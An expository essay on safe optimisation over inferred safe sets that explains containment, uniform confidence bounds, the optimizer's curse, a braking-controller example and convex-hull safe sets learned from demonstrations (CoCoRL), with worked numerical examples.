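# Safety guarantees in optimisation over inferred safe sets: proof and the absence of observed violations

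## What an inferred safe set is

Safe optimisation is the search for the best option under a safety constraint that nobody fully knows in advance. An engineer may want the controller settings that make a robot most accurate without wrecking it. A physician may want the pattern of electrical stimulation that best helps a patient recover from a spinal cord injury without causing pain. Neither has a list of the safe options, but both can try an option, measure the result, and infer whether similar options are safe. The options inferred to be safe make up an *inferred safe set*, or *estimated safe set*, which may contain unsafe options if the inference is wrong.

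Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm that works this way, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Engineers have since used SafeOpt or its variants to tune machines including quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots, according to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*.

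### The problem

Let x be an option, f(x) how good it is, and g(x) a quantity that must not fall below a threshold h. The *true safe set*, {x : g(x) ≥ h}, contains every option that satisfies this constraint, whether or not anyone knows which they are. The task is to find the x in that set with the largest f(x), when the only way to learn about f or g is to try an option and take a noisy measurement.

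Sui and colleagues used one function as both the objective and the safety constraint, so a therapy's value had to be as high as possible and never drop below h. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses separate functions for them, because an aggressive robot controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot and break a limit.

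The tutorial by Stenger and colleagues uses the cart-pole, a standard test system in which a cart slides along a rail, balances a hinged pole, and follows commands to jump to new positions. The tutorial tunes one number in the controller, a gain x between −10 and −2, and each trial lasts 30 seconds. Suppose we add a hazard, a buffer that fills the last 10 cm at each end of the rail. Let g(x) be the smallest distance, in centimetres, between the cart and either end of the rail during a trial at gain x. Then the safety threshold h is 10, and the cart crashes if g(x) is below 10. The objective f(x) is how accurately the cart follows its commands.

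As Berkenkamp and colleagues remark, if the engineer knew g, she could exclude the unsafe gains and optimise over the rest. Because she doesn't know g, she has to build her own list of gains to optimise over.

### From data to an estimated safe set

She needs somewhere to start, usually one or more settings that simulation or experience has already shown to be safe. She also needs an assumption that connects the settings she has tried to the ones she has not. Sui and colleagues write that without one, this is "clearly a hopeless task". In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise say that, without structural assumptions, nobody can certify any way of acting as safe for a robot with unknown dynamics.

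A common assumption is a limit on how fast g can change. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the largest rate at which its value can change, so that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between two options. Suppose the engineer assumes L = 8, meaning that moving the gain by one unit changes the clearance by at most 8 cm. A trial at gain −6 leaves 30 cm of clearance. At gain −4, two units away, the clearance must then be at least 30 − 16 = 14 cm, so she can count −4 as safe without trying it. At −3 the same calculation guarantees only 6 cm, which is not enough to show that the gain is safe, so she leaves it off the list even though it may well be safe.

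Measurements are noisy, so she should not treat the 30 cm as exact. Suppose her statistics support only a lower confidence bound of 26 cm. Clearance can then fall by 16 cm before reaching the threshold, which allows two units of gain in either direction, so her estimated safe set runs from −8 to −4. SafeOpt likewise adds an option to the set if the lower bound at some option already in it, minus L times the distance between them, is at least h. Each trial can tighten the bounds and let more options in. Other versions drop the Lipschitz step. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error band at every option, tried or not, and admit any option where the bottom of the error band lies above h. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes this rule.

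*Containment* means that every option in the estimated safe set is also in the true safe set. If the truly safe gains run from −9 to −3.2, containment holds for the engineer's set of −8 to −4. She misses some usable gains at the edges, but any gain an optimiser picks from her set is safe. If the safe gains run only from −7.5 to −3.2, containment fails, because her set includes unsafe gains between −8 and −7.5. If her bound of 26 cm was right, the clearance must have fallen by more than 10 cm per unit of gain on that side, so her L of 8 was too small. Such a mismatch between what a method assumes and what is true is called *misspecification*.

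Containment runs in one direction only. An empty set has it trivially, so containment alone is no sign that a method is any use.

Papers tend to call both sets "the safe set", which blurs this distinction. In Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the phrase means the states a robot must actually stay in. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), it means the parameters that are safe with high probability according to the method's bounds. "The algorithm samples only within the safe set" is therefore a safety claim if the phrase has the first meaning, but only a description of the algorithm if it has the second.

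A *violation* is a chosen or tried option that breaks the real constraint, whether or not anyone notices. A cart that comes within 9.5 cm of the rail's end has violated the constraint even if its position sensor read 10.5 cm.

"The real constraint" can mean two things when repeated trials of the same option differ. Sui and colleagues put the threshold on the option's expected value, which is its average over the noise. This is appropriate if the noise is only sensor error. But if the cart itself runs a little differently each time, because of a draught or a slightly different start, it can still hit the buffer on a bad run with a gain whose average clearance is 12 cm. Stenger and colleagues instead constrain the noisy outcome of each trial, which is stricter. Both formulations are called safe Bayesian optimisation.

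### Bounds at one option and bounds at all of them

A *pointwise bound* on the error holds with a stated probability at one option fixed in advance. A *uniform bound* is stronger because it holds with that probability at all options at once and, where the method needs it, at all times.

Even if each bound is very likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct can be much lower. Dividing the gains from −10 to −2 into steps of 0.1 gives 81 settings. If each setting has a lower bound on its clearance that is correct with probability 95%, about four of the 81 bounds will be wrong on average, and one in the wrong place is enough to cause a crash. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 81 being right would be 0.95 to the power 81, or about 1.6%. Errors at neighbouring gains tend to occur together, so the real chance is higher, but we can't work out how much higher from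 the 95% figure alone.

A crude way to a uniform bound is to demand much more at each setting. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.05/81, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. The bounds also change after every trial, and each revision is another opportunity for error. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore state the requirement for a function f, a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u as

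P[ℓₜ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for all x and all t ≥ 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

where t counts the trials and δ is the *failure probability*, the chance with which the guarantee is allowed to fail. They point out that the error band of a Gaussian process is a pointwise measure, so a method cannot simply read its safety bounds off it. They also specify what is random. The true function is fixed, and the probability comes from the process that generates the data, such as the noise in the measurements.

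### Safe at the end, at every trial, or over time

"Safe" can describe only the final answer. In what Stenger and colleagues call constrained Bayesian optimisation, the search may crash the cart any number of times, provided that the gain it returns satisfies the constraint. This is reasonable in a simulator, or when the cart is cheap and the buffer is soft. Some methods allow only a fixed number of failures.

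When trials are run on expensive hardware or on a patient, every trial must be safe, as well as the final choice. SafeOpt aims for this, which is much harder than making only the final choice safe, because the method must avoid unsafe options before it has learned which they are. Vignola and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, ensure safety only once learning has converged and may break constraints before then.

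Safety over time is a separate matter, because g(x) in the cart example covers only one sequence of commands lasting 30 seconds. Sui and colleagues restrict themselves to problems in which one decision does not change the situation in which the next is made, but commands to a moving machine do change it. Suppose the cart is 20 cm from the end of the rail, travelling at 1 metre per second, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It is still 10 cm clear of the buffer, so it breaks no rule at this instant, but it needs 25 cm to stop. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the same warning about a robot that is inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop. A set that is safe over time must exclude such states and keep only those from which the available controls can hold the system inside the set.

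### How strict the constraint is

Researchers also differ over how strictly a constraint must hold. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank constraints in three levels. The highest level is the *hard constraint*, which the system must satisfy at every step. The middle level is a constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability. The lowest level includes constraints that the method only encourages, by penalising violations, and limits on expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common formulations, and the limit on expected cost is among the most popular.

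A limit on an average can allow a controller that crashes and rule out one that never does. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.5 minutes of repair per 30-second episode. Controller A crashes in 4 episodes out of 100, each crash takes 10 minutes to repair, and the other 96 episodes need no repair. Its average is 40/100 = 0.4 minutes, so it meets the limit. Controller B never crashes, but it breaks the limit because it wears the bearings slightly, which takes 0.6 minutes to repair after every episode.

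Vignola and colleagues state explicitly that their constraint applies to expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that each individual run stays under the limit. Controller A is "safe" under an expected-cost constraint of this kind.

A limit on an average sometimes implies a limit on a probability. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If that expected number is below 0.02, the chance of a crash is below 2%. But this condition is conservative. A controller that crashes in 1% of episodes, and then lies against the buffer for ten one-second steps, has an expected count of 0.1, so it fails the limit on the expected count even though it meets the 2% limit on crashes. Mestres and colleagues likewise find that a suitable choice of cost can imply a limit on the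 probability of collision, but that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

A permitted rate of crashes differs from the failure probability δ of a guarantee, though the two are easy to confuse. If a constraint allows a crash in 5% of episodes, one expects five crashes over 100 independent episodes at that rate, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.6%. Guaranteeing a hard constraint with δ = 0.05 is a far stronger promise, because the chance of even one violation in the whole tuning run, however many trials it has, is then at most 5%. A guarantee can also combine the two. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues guarantees, with high probability over the learning process, that a limit on an average holds in every episode.

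### Two claims about safety

Someone who calls a method safe may mean either that no violation can occur if assumptions A hold (a *conditional guarantee*) or that no violation occurred in n trials (a *violation-free record*).

SafeOpt's main theorem is a good example of a conditional guarantee. It assumes that the function has a known Lipschitz constant, that the starting options are safe, and that the noise averages to zero and stays within a known bound. It also needs an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how irregular the function is relative to the chosen kernel, which is the part of the Gaussian process that sets how strongly the values at two options are correlated. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option the algorithm tries during the whole run satisfies the constraint. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can come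 only from the assumptions and structure in the problem setup. The engineer who took L to be 8 reasoned validly from that assumption, but her safe set still contained an unsafe option.

A record of trials without violations requires no Lipschitz constant, but it covers only the settings somebody has tried. If the engineer runs trials at gains of −6, −5 and −4.5, none crashes, but her estimated safe set still contains the gains between −8 and −7.5 that would wreck the cart. A short record is weak evidence even for a single fixed setting. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 independent trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 13.9%.

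Papers often present a safety proof alongside a record of no observed violations, and it takes some care to see which one supports a given result. Mestres and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on how far a policy can exceed its safety limit during training. They then use the method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, and report that the drone flew between waypoints without a collision. They also state that their implementation in these experiments does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore does not cover the flights, and the claim that they were safe rests on the absence of observed collisions.

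## Does a safe answer follow from a conservative safe set?

The case for optimising inside an estimated safe set is a short argument with two premises:

1. Containment: every option in the estimated safe set is truly safe.
2. Membership: the option that the optimiser returns is in the estimated safe set.

If the estimated safe set Ŝ is contained in the true safe set S, and the returned option x̂ is in Ŝ, then x̂ is in S, so it is truly safe.

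This argument doesn't depend on the objective. The engineer with the cart could ask for the most accurate gain, the most energy-efficient one or the noisiest one, and every answer would be safe. The optimiser doesn't have to work well either. If it stops early or gets stuck at a local optimum, the gain it returns will be less accurate but still safe.

By the same argument, if containment holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the answer is safe with at least that probability, even if somebody picks the objective after seeing the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves the safety of an algorithm similar to SafeOpt in this way, provided that it samples only within its estimated safe set.

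Conversely, suppose the estimated set contains an unsafe option x′. If the objective equals 1 at x′ and 0 everywhere else, an exact optimiser returns x′. The answer is therefore safe under every objective exactly when the estimated set lies inside the true safe set. Under a particular objective, the answer can be safe without containment. If the engineer's estimated set runs from −8 to −4 and gains below −7.5 are unsafe, the optimiser returns a safe gain when accuracy peaks at −6 but an unsafe one when it peaks at −7.8. She can't rely on the peak being at a safe gain, because she is running the optimisation to find out where it is.

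So "conservative" has to mean that the set is contained in the true safe set, because a smaller set is not necessarily safer. If she doubts her set and halves it, keeping −8 to −6, she still keeps every unsafe gain it contained. The set from −7.5 to −3.2 is longer than her original set but contains no unsafe gains.

Estimates can also be quite wrong without causing violations, as long as the errors don't let an unsafe option into the safe set. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) tests this by adding errors to the quantities used to choose between strategies under a budget. Random errors of up to 30% that averaged to zero caused no violations, though they made the chosen strategies worse. Systematic errors increased violations only once they were large enough for an infeasible strategy to be judged feasible. A more cautious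 rule, based on an upper bound, tolerated systematic errors of up to 30% without violations, but led to worse outcomes at every level of error.

### Why data alone cannot establish containment

Suppose the engineer has tried gains of −6, −5 and −4.5, her sensor is perfect, and all three trials were safe. One clearance function that fits her measurements stays above 10 cm everywhere. Another is the same except for a narrow dip at −5.5, where the cart hits the end of the rail. Her data would be identical in both cases, so any method that admits −5.5 based on these data is wrong in one of them. More trials would narrow the gaps between tested gains, but a narrower dip would still fit. To admit −5.5, she has to assume something about the function that rules out the dip.

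Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, put this in a general form. Their learner starts with a class of functions, any of which might be the true constraint. After each round it discards the functions that fit the measurements too badly, and it certifies an option only if every remaining function makes that option safe. If the class contains all functions, trials can never certify an untried option. Restricting the class to functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 8 gives the kind of interval the engineer computed. Other restrictions lead to other sets. Assuming convexity lets the learner certify options that lie between safe demonstrations, and SafeOpt assumes a limit on how irregular the function is.

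Every such restriction can be false, and if the true function is not in the class, the learner may discard all the functions that would have indicated the danger. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) gives an example in which a safe set built from invalid confidence bounds includes unsafe points, while one built from a Lipschitz condition for the same problem does not. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ask that users be able to check whether the assumptions are reasonable, because these applications do not allow a tuning phase in which failures are acceptable.

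The first trial also needs an assumption. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) considers a system whose behaviour depends on two unknown numbers. If nothing is known about those numbers, no first action is safe for all their possible values. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that their class of models contains the true dynamics and that at least one policy is safe under every model in the class.

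Without a safe starting option, the learner has an empty safe set, but a non-empty set can be nearly as useless. Sridharan and Yoo give an example that is easiest to see in one dimension. Let the action a be a number between −1 and 1, and let the constraint be f·a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown number in the same range. The learner knows only that a = 0 is safe. Trying a = 0 gives zero plus noise whatever f is, so the learner finds out nothing about f. At least one direction, positive or negative, is safe, but the learner can never tell which, so it stays at zero forever.

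They also prove a more general result. If the learner knows the constraint value exactly at every certified option, and every other option is unsafe under some constraint function consistent with what it knows, then the certified set cannot grow. Suppose the best certified option is worse than the best truly safe option by an amount c. Then any learner that must stay safe falls short of the best truly safe option by at least c in every round.

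### How optimisation selects errors

A safe set can be right about almost every option and still lead to an unsafe answer almost every time. Suppose there are 1,000 options. In 900 of them the cart stays well clear of the buffer, and the method admits them all. The other 100 fall just short of the required clearance, and the method wrongly admits each of these with probability 5%, independently. Suppose also that every unsafe option has a higher reward than any safe one, as can happen when pushing a machine harder improves its performance until it breaks.

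On average, the method lets in five unsafe options. An option picked at random from the set would be unsafe about 0.55% of the time, so the set would look excellent in a check of randomly drawn members. But the optimiser picks the option with the highest reward, so it returns an unsafe one whenever at least one has got in, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The same effect is well known for estimates of value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option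 falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Similarly, if several options have the same true clearance, the one that looks safest probably owes some of its apparent clearance to luck.

More careful statistics may not remove systematic errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods, which estimate a policy's benefit from a predictive model, still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%. A common defence is to choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another trained on separate data, but this fails if both models have the same bias. For example, statistical models often pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and an optimiser can move decisions into those regions. The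 paper is about estimated benefits, but a predicted safety margin can be wrong in the same way.

*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) reports such a failure for a constraint. In a synthetic problem, a single constraint model fitted to all the data led the optimiser to a point that badly violated the real constraint, because the data were unevenly spread. A method that refitted the model locally, and kept each step within a region supported by data, found a feasible point with a smaller dataset. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for violations of learned constraints inside mathematical programs, where the solver moves towards extreme points and small model errors become violations.

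If the constraint is hard, the engineer can't try the chosen option to see whether it is safe, because the trial itself could violate the constraint.

### What a uniform bound costs

The engineer can instead demand more evidence for each option. She doesn't know which 100 options are unsafe, so, as with the 81 gains earlier, she has to split a total risk of 5% among all 1,000, which leaves 0.005% for each. This correction, called the *union bound*, holds whether or not the errors are independent.

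Lowering the error rate per option requires a wider margin. Suppose her clearance estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. To keep the error rate at 5% per option, she admits an option if its estimated clearance is at least 1.64 cm above the threshold. For an error rate of 0.005%, she needs a margin of 3.89 cm. A safe option whose true clearance is 3 cm above the threshold has a 91% chance of entering the set under the looser rule, but only a 19% chance under the stricter one. To shrink the wider margin back to 1.64 cm, she would need about 5.6 times as many measurements of each option.

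The margin grows slowly with the number of options, reaching 5.33 cm for a million. But a continuous range contains infinitely many gains, and dividing the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them leaves zero for each. The structural assumptions are needed again here because they let a bound at one gain limit the error at nearby gains. For example, the confidence band of Vignola and colleagues holds simultaneously for all states, actions and episodes, and its width depends on their assumed limit on the RKHS norm.

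A pointwise condition can still hold for the option an optimiser selects if the probabilities are Bayesian and the prior is right. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, require only that the chosen option satisfy each constraint with a stated probability, given the data. One of their examples is a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters must like. Their model starts from a prior distribution over possible constraint functions and updates it with each measurement. If the prior correctly describes how such functions arise, the stated probability is right for whichever recipe the optimiser picks, because it already takes into account all the data that led to the pick. Smith and Winkler also recommend Bayesian methods as a cure for the optimizer's curse. But the stated probability is an average over all the functions the prior might have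 produced, so the failure rate can be much higher for one particular function, such as the clearance of the engineer's actual cart.

### The braking example

More data does not necessarily make violations rarer. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows this with a vehicle that approaches a wall. Each episode starts at distance D from the wall. The controller chooses the entry speed v, where higher is better, and then brakes as hard as it can. The braking strength θ is fixed but unknown. The vehicle stops after travelling v²/(2θ), so the highest safe speed is √(2Dθ). Each episode yields a measurement of θ with normally distributed noise, and the vehicle then returns to the start.

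Suppose the controller averages its n measurements to get an estimate θ̂ and enters at the highest speed that estimate allows, √(2Dθ̂). The stopping distance is then D·θ̂/θ, so the vehicle hits the wall whenever θ̂ exceeds θ. The errors are symmetric, so this happens with probability one half for any n.

The overshoot shrinks as measurements accumulate. In Saligrama's simulation, D and θ are both 1, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.3. If D is in metres, the vehicle overshoots by about 8 cm on average, when it overshoots at all, after 9 measurements, and by about 8 mm after 900. This is a real improvement if the wall is a foam barrier, but the controller still violates a hard constraint half the time.

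The controller treats all speeds up to √(2Dθ̂) as safe, but this set lies within the true safe set only when θ̂ ≤ θ. The fastest speed is always at the edge of the controller's set, where any error matters. The problem also arises outside braking. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that, when one optimises against a sample instead of the true distribution, the probability of an over-optimistic result does not vanish as the sample grows.

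The controller can limit the risk of overshooting in a single episode by subtracting a margin m from its estimate of θ, which gives a lower confidence bound. The probability of overshooting is then 1 − Φ(√n·m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a 5% risk, the margin must be 1.64·σ/√n. This margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the vehicle gets faster while the risk stays at 5%.

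But that 5% applies to every episode, so the expected number of collisions over 5,000 episodes is about 250. If the run continues without limit, a collision is certain, because the estimate keeps fluctuating and eventually leaves any band of this kind. Without a margin, a violation is likely much sooner. Saligrama gives the exact probability of at least one violation by episode t as 1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where n = t − 1 and C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is 82% by episode 11 and 94% by episode 101.

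A whole run needs a margin that is valid at all times at once. With the settings in Saligrama's simulation, the margin after n measurements is

bₙ = (σ/n)·√(2(n + 1)·ln(√(n + 1)/δ)).

In the proof, Saligrama uses the measurements to construct a quantity that behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The quantity is large when the estimate is far from θ, so bounding it at all times also bounds the estimate's distance from θ at all times.

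The table compares the three rules at a 5% risk. The speed losses are for an estimate that happens to be exactly right.

| Rule | After 9 measurements | After 900 measurements | Risk of overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | no speed lost | no speed lost | 50% in each episode |
| Margin for one episode | 9% slower | 1% slower | 5% in each episode |
| Margin for the whole run | 17% slower | 2% slower | at most 5% over all episodes together |

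Protecting the whole run is demanding at first but becomes easy later. The protection still depends on assumptions, including that the noise is normally distributed with a known spread and that the brakes don't wear out.

Saligrama also simulated 20,000 runs of 5,000 episodes each with the whole-run margin, using a much smaller δ of one in 25 million, and saw no violations. At that risk level, the expected number of violating runs is at most 0.0008, so the simulation could hardly have tested the bound. Saligrama therefore bases the safety claim on the proof rather than on the absence of violations in simulation.

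### When the answer is not in the set

Even if containment holds, the optimiser may return a point outside the estimated set, because numerical solvers usually satisfy constraints only up to a small tolerance. The engineer's set ends at a gain of −4, where her lower bound on the clearance is exactly 10 cm. If the solver returns −3.9999, her bound there is 9.9992 cm, and she has no proof that the gain is safe. She can easily fix this by giving the solver a threshold of 10.01 cm, so that the point it returns is still inside the set despite small errors.

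Larger gaps arise when the exact problem is too hard to solve. To be safe under every plausible model of a robot, a policy must pass a worst-case test over infinitely many models. Vignola and colleagues point out that earlier methods replaced this test with heuristics and so lost their guarantees. A policy that passes the heuristic test may fail the exact one and so lie outside the set that the theorem covers.

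Their own method draws M models at random and requires the policy to be safe, with some margin, under all of them. The proof requires at least one drawn model to be close to the truth. If each draw is close with probability p, the chance that all M miss is (1 − p)ᴹ, and M must be large enough to bring this below δ. Their lower bound on p falls exponentially with the number of state variables and with the square of the assumed RKHS norm. If p were one in a billion, δ = 0.05 would require about three billion models. They report that far fewer were enough to obtain safe policies in the runs they tried, but the theorem doesn't cover a run with fewer models than it requires.

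Sometimes an optimiser has no safe answer to return. *Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs* (2026) notes that errors in predicted constraint limits can leave an optimisation problem with no feasible point. An offline program can report this and stop, but a moving vehicle will do something even without an answer, so its designers need a fallback action and a separate argument that the fallback is safe.

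A designer can at least enforce membership in the estimated set because that set, unlike the true one, is known. Sridharan and Yoo let one algorithm propose an action from a larger, optimistic set that may include unsafe actions. For linear constraints, a second step scales the proposal down towards zero, which is known to be safe, until it falls within the estimated set. If the proposal is a force of 5 newtons and the learner can certify only 4 in that direction, it applies 4. When scaling makes no sense, the designer can test whether the proposed option is in the set before using it, and fall back on a certified option if it isn't.

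## Safe sets built from safe demonstrations

The engineer with the cart had to run her own trials. In many tasks, though, people have been acting safely for years, and a system can infer a safe set from records of what they did. Drivers, for example, head for different places at different speeds, but nearly all try to keep their distance and stay on the road.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which builds a safe set from safe demonstrations. It requires neither the demonstrators' goals nor examples of unsafe behaviour. The proof that this set lies within the true safe set takes only a few lines, so it is easy to see where each assumption is used.

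### Average costs and features

CoCoRL works in a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a standard model of a task with many steps. At step t the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, which leads to a new state with some probability. A policy π chooses the actions. Each action earns a reward, which the system tries to maximise, and incurs one or more costs between 0 and 1, which it must limit. The expected total of cost j is

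Jⱼ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where E denotes the average over random runs and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy is safe if Jⱼ(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every cost j. Since this limits only an average, a policy in the driving experiment of Lindner and colleagues can count as safe with collisions in almost 5% of its steps.

The learner is not given the costs or the limits, but it has a list z(s, a) of d *features*, which are numbers describing each state and action, such as whether the car is over the speed limit. The *feature expectations* z(π) of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of its features, computed in the same way as the totals for costs.

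The central assumption is that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, cⱼ(s, a) = wⱼ·z(s, a), with unknown weights wⱼ. Therefore Jⱼ(π) = wⱼ·z(π). Whether a policy is safe then depends only on the d numbers in z(π), so we can picture each policy as a point in d-dimensional space.

### Why mixtures of safe policies are safe

Suppose π₁ and π₂ are both safe. Before each run, toss a coin that lands heads with probability λ. Follow π₁ for the whole run after heads and π₂ after tails. The feature expectations of this mixture are λz(π₁) + (1 − λ)z(π₂), so its expected cost is

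wⱼ·[λz(π₁) + (1 − λ)z(π₂)] = λJⱼ(π₁) + (1 − λ)Jⱼ(π₂) ≤ λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The equality on the left holds because the costs are linear, and the inequality holds because both policies are safe. The argument works for any weights and limits, so the learner doesn't need to know them. Any other policy with the same feature expectations has the same expected costs, so it is safe too, even if it behaves nothing like the coin toss.

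The calculation extends to weighted averages of any number of demonstrations. These averages form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which in two dimensions is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. CoCoRL's estimated safe set consists of all policies whose feature expectations lie in the hull. Theorem 1 of Lindner and colleagues states that every policy in this set is safe. The estimated set is therefore contained in the true safe set, so the two-premise argument of the last section applies to any optimiser that stays inside the hull.

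Theorem 2 lets the learner optimise over this set. The hull has flat faces, and each face corresponds to a linear inequality on z(π), which has the same form as a limit on an expected cost. The learner can therefore use these inequalities as the constraints of a new CMDP and maximise any reward with a standard algorithm.

A corollary shows that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, the true limits might coincide with the faces of the hull, in which case all the demonstrations would be safe but that policy would not. The demonstrations can't rule this out, even if the demonstrators were optimal for their own rewards.

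### One set of demonstrations, two constraints

Suppose a factory discharges two chemicals into a large tank. Let x and y be the average amounts discharged of each, in tonnes per day, ignoring discounting. Three operators have run the factory safely, with averages of (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2). The convex hull of these three points is the triangle given by x ≥ 0.2, y ≥ 0.2 and x + y ≤ 0.8.

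If the real constraint is x + y ≤ 1, every point in the triangle satisfies it, so the true safe set contains the hull. It also contains points outside the hull, such as (0.1, 0.1), which represents a smaller discharge of both chemicals than any operator's. CoCoRL leaves this point out because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer, since for some features, such as the distance to the next car, more is safer.

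Now suppose the chemicals react with each other, and the real constraint is xy ≤ 0.13. The values of xy for the three demonstrations are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, so all three are still safe. But if the factory alternates daily between the first two operators' routines, it discharges an average of 0.4 tonnes of each chemical. The tank mixes many days' discharges, so the constraint applies to the average, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 violates it. The point (0.4, 0.4) is in the hull, so containment fails, even though every demonstration was safe and every measurement exact. The proof doesn't apply because xy is not a weighted sum of x and y.

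An experiment could easily miss this failure. If profit is a weighted sum of x and y, some corner of the triangle always gives the highest profit, and each corner is a routine already known to be safe. A solver might return (0.4, 0.4) if profit is proportional to x + y, because the first two routines and every point between them are then equally profitable, but with most other weights it returns a corner. The interior of the hull matters more when the reward depends on something the features leave out, or when the environment changes so that the old routines have different effects.

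This limits what one of the tests by Lindner and colleagues can show. They generated random linear constraints and random linear rewards for a single-state task whose features are the action. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL returned no unsafe solution. But a linear reward has an optimum at one of the demonstrations, and the demonstrations were safe by construction. The test could have given the same result with a constraint like xy ≤ 0.13.

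### How the assumptions can fail

Theorem 1 requires every demonstration to be safe. An unsafe demonstration would also be in the hull, so the hull would not be contained in the safe set. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 1 and a fourth operator averages (0.7, 0.7), but nobody notices the violation. If profit rises with both x and y, the optimiser returns this operator's routine, no matter how many safe operators there are.

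CoCoRL's procedure for choosing demonstrations can make this worse. To limit the number of faces, it starts from one demonstration and repeatedly adds the one furthest from the current hull, stopping when the remaining ones are close enough. Dropping a demonstration can only shrink the hull, so the procedure is harmless when all the demonstrations are safe. But it is likely to add an unsafe outlier early and may never add ordinary safe demonstrations.

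The features also have to capture whatever makes behaviour dangerous. Suppose the features for driving are the share of time spent speeding and the share spent too close to the car ahead. Three drivers have the values (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and none ever does both at once. A new policy that speeds and tailgates simultaneously for 40% of the time has the value (0.4, 0.4), so it lies inside the hull and counts as safe. A policy that copies one of the first two drivers, chosen by coin toss, has the same value but never combines the two faults. If the real constraint limits the time spent doing both at once, the coin-toss policy is safe and the new policy isn't, even though their feature values are identical.

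Adding a third feature, for doing both at once, would solve the problem. Its value is zero for all three drivers, so the hull would admit only policies that never combine the faults. More generally, if there are finitely many states and actions, the learner can use the expected discounted time spent on each state-action pair as the features. Every cost is linear in these features, so the linearity assumption always holds. But a 10 × 10 grid with five actions has 500 such features, and 100 demonstrations span at most 99 dimensions, so the hull covers very little of that space.

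Thin hulls also cause numerical problems. A solver can rarely stay exactly on a flat slice, so Lindner and colleagues' code lets policies deviate from it slightly. Theorem 1 doesn't cover policies that deviate.

### Estimating the feature expectations

So far the learner has known each demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. In practice it often must estimate them by averaging over recorded runs, and an estimated corner can lie outside the true safe set even when the demonstrator is safe. Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues therefore gives a weaker guarantee. If there are enough runs from each demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any limit by more than a tolerance ε.

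This bound holds uniformly over infinitely many policies, but it needs only one error bound for each demonstrator and constraint. If the estimated cost at every corner is within ε of the true cost, then by linearity the same is true of every mixture. For k demonstrators and m constraints, a union bound over km estimates is enough.

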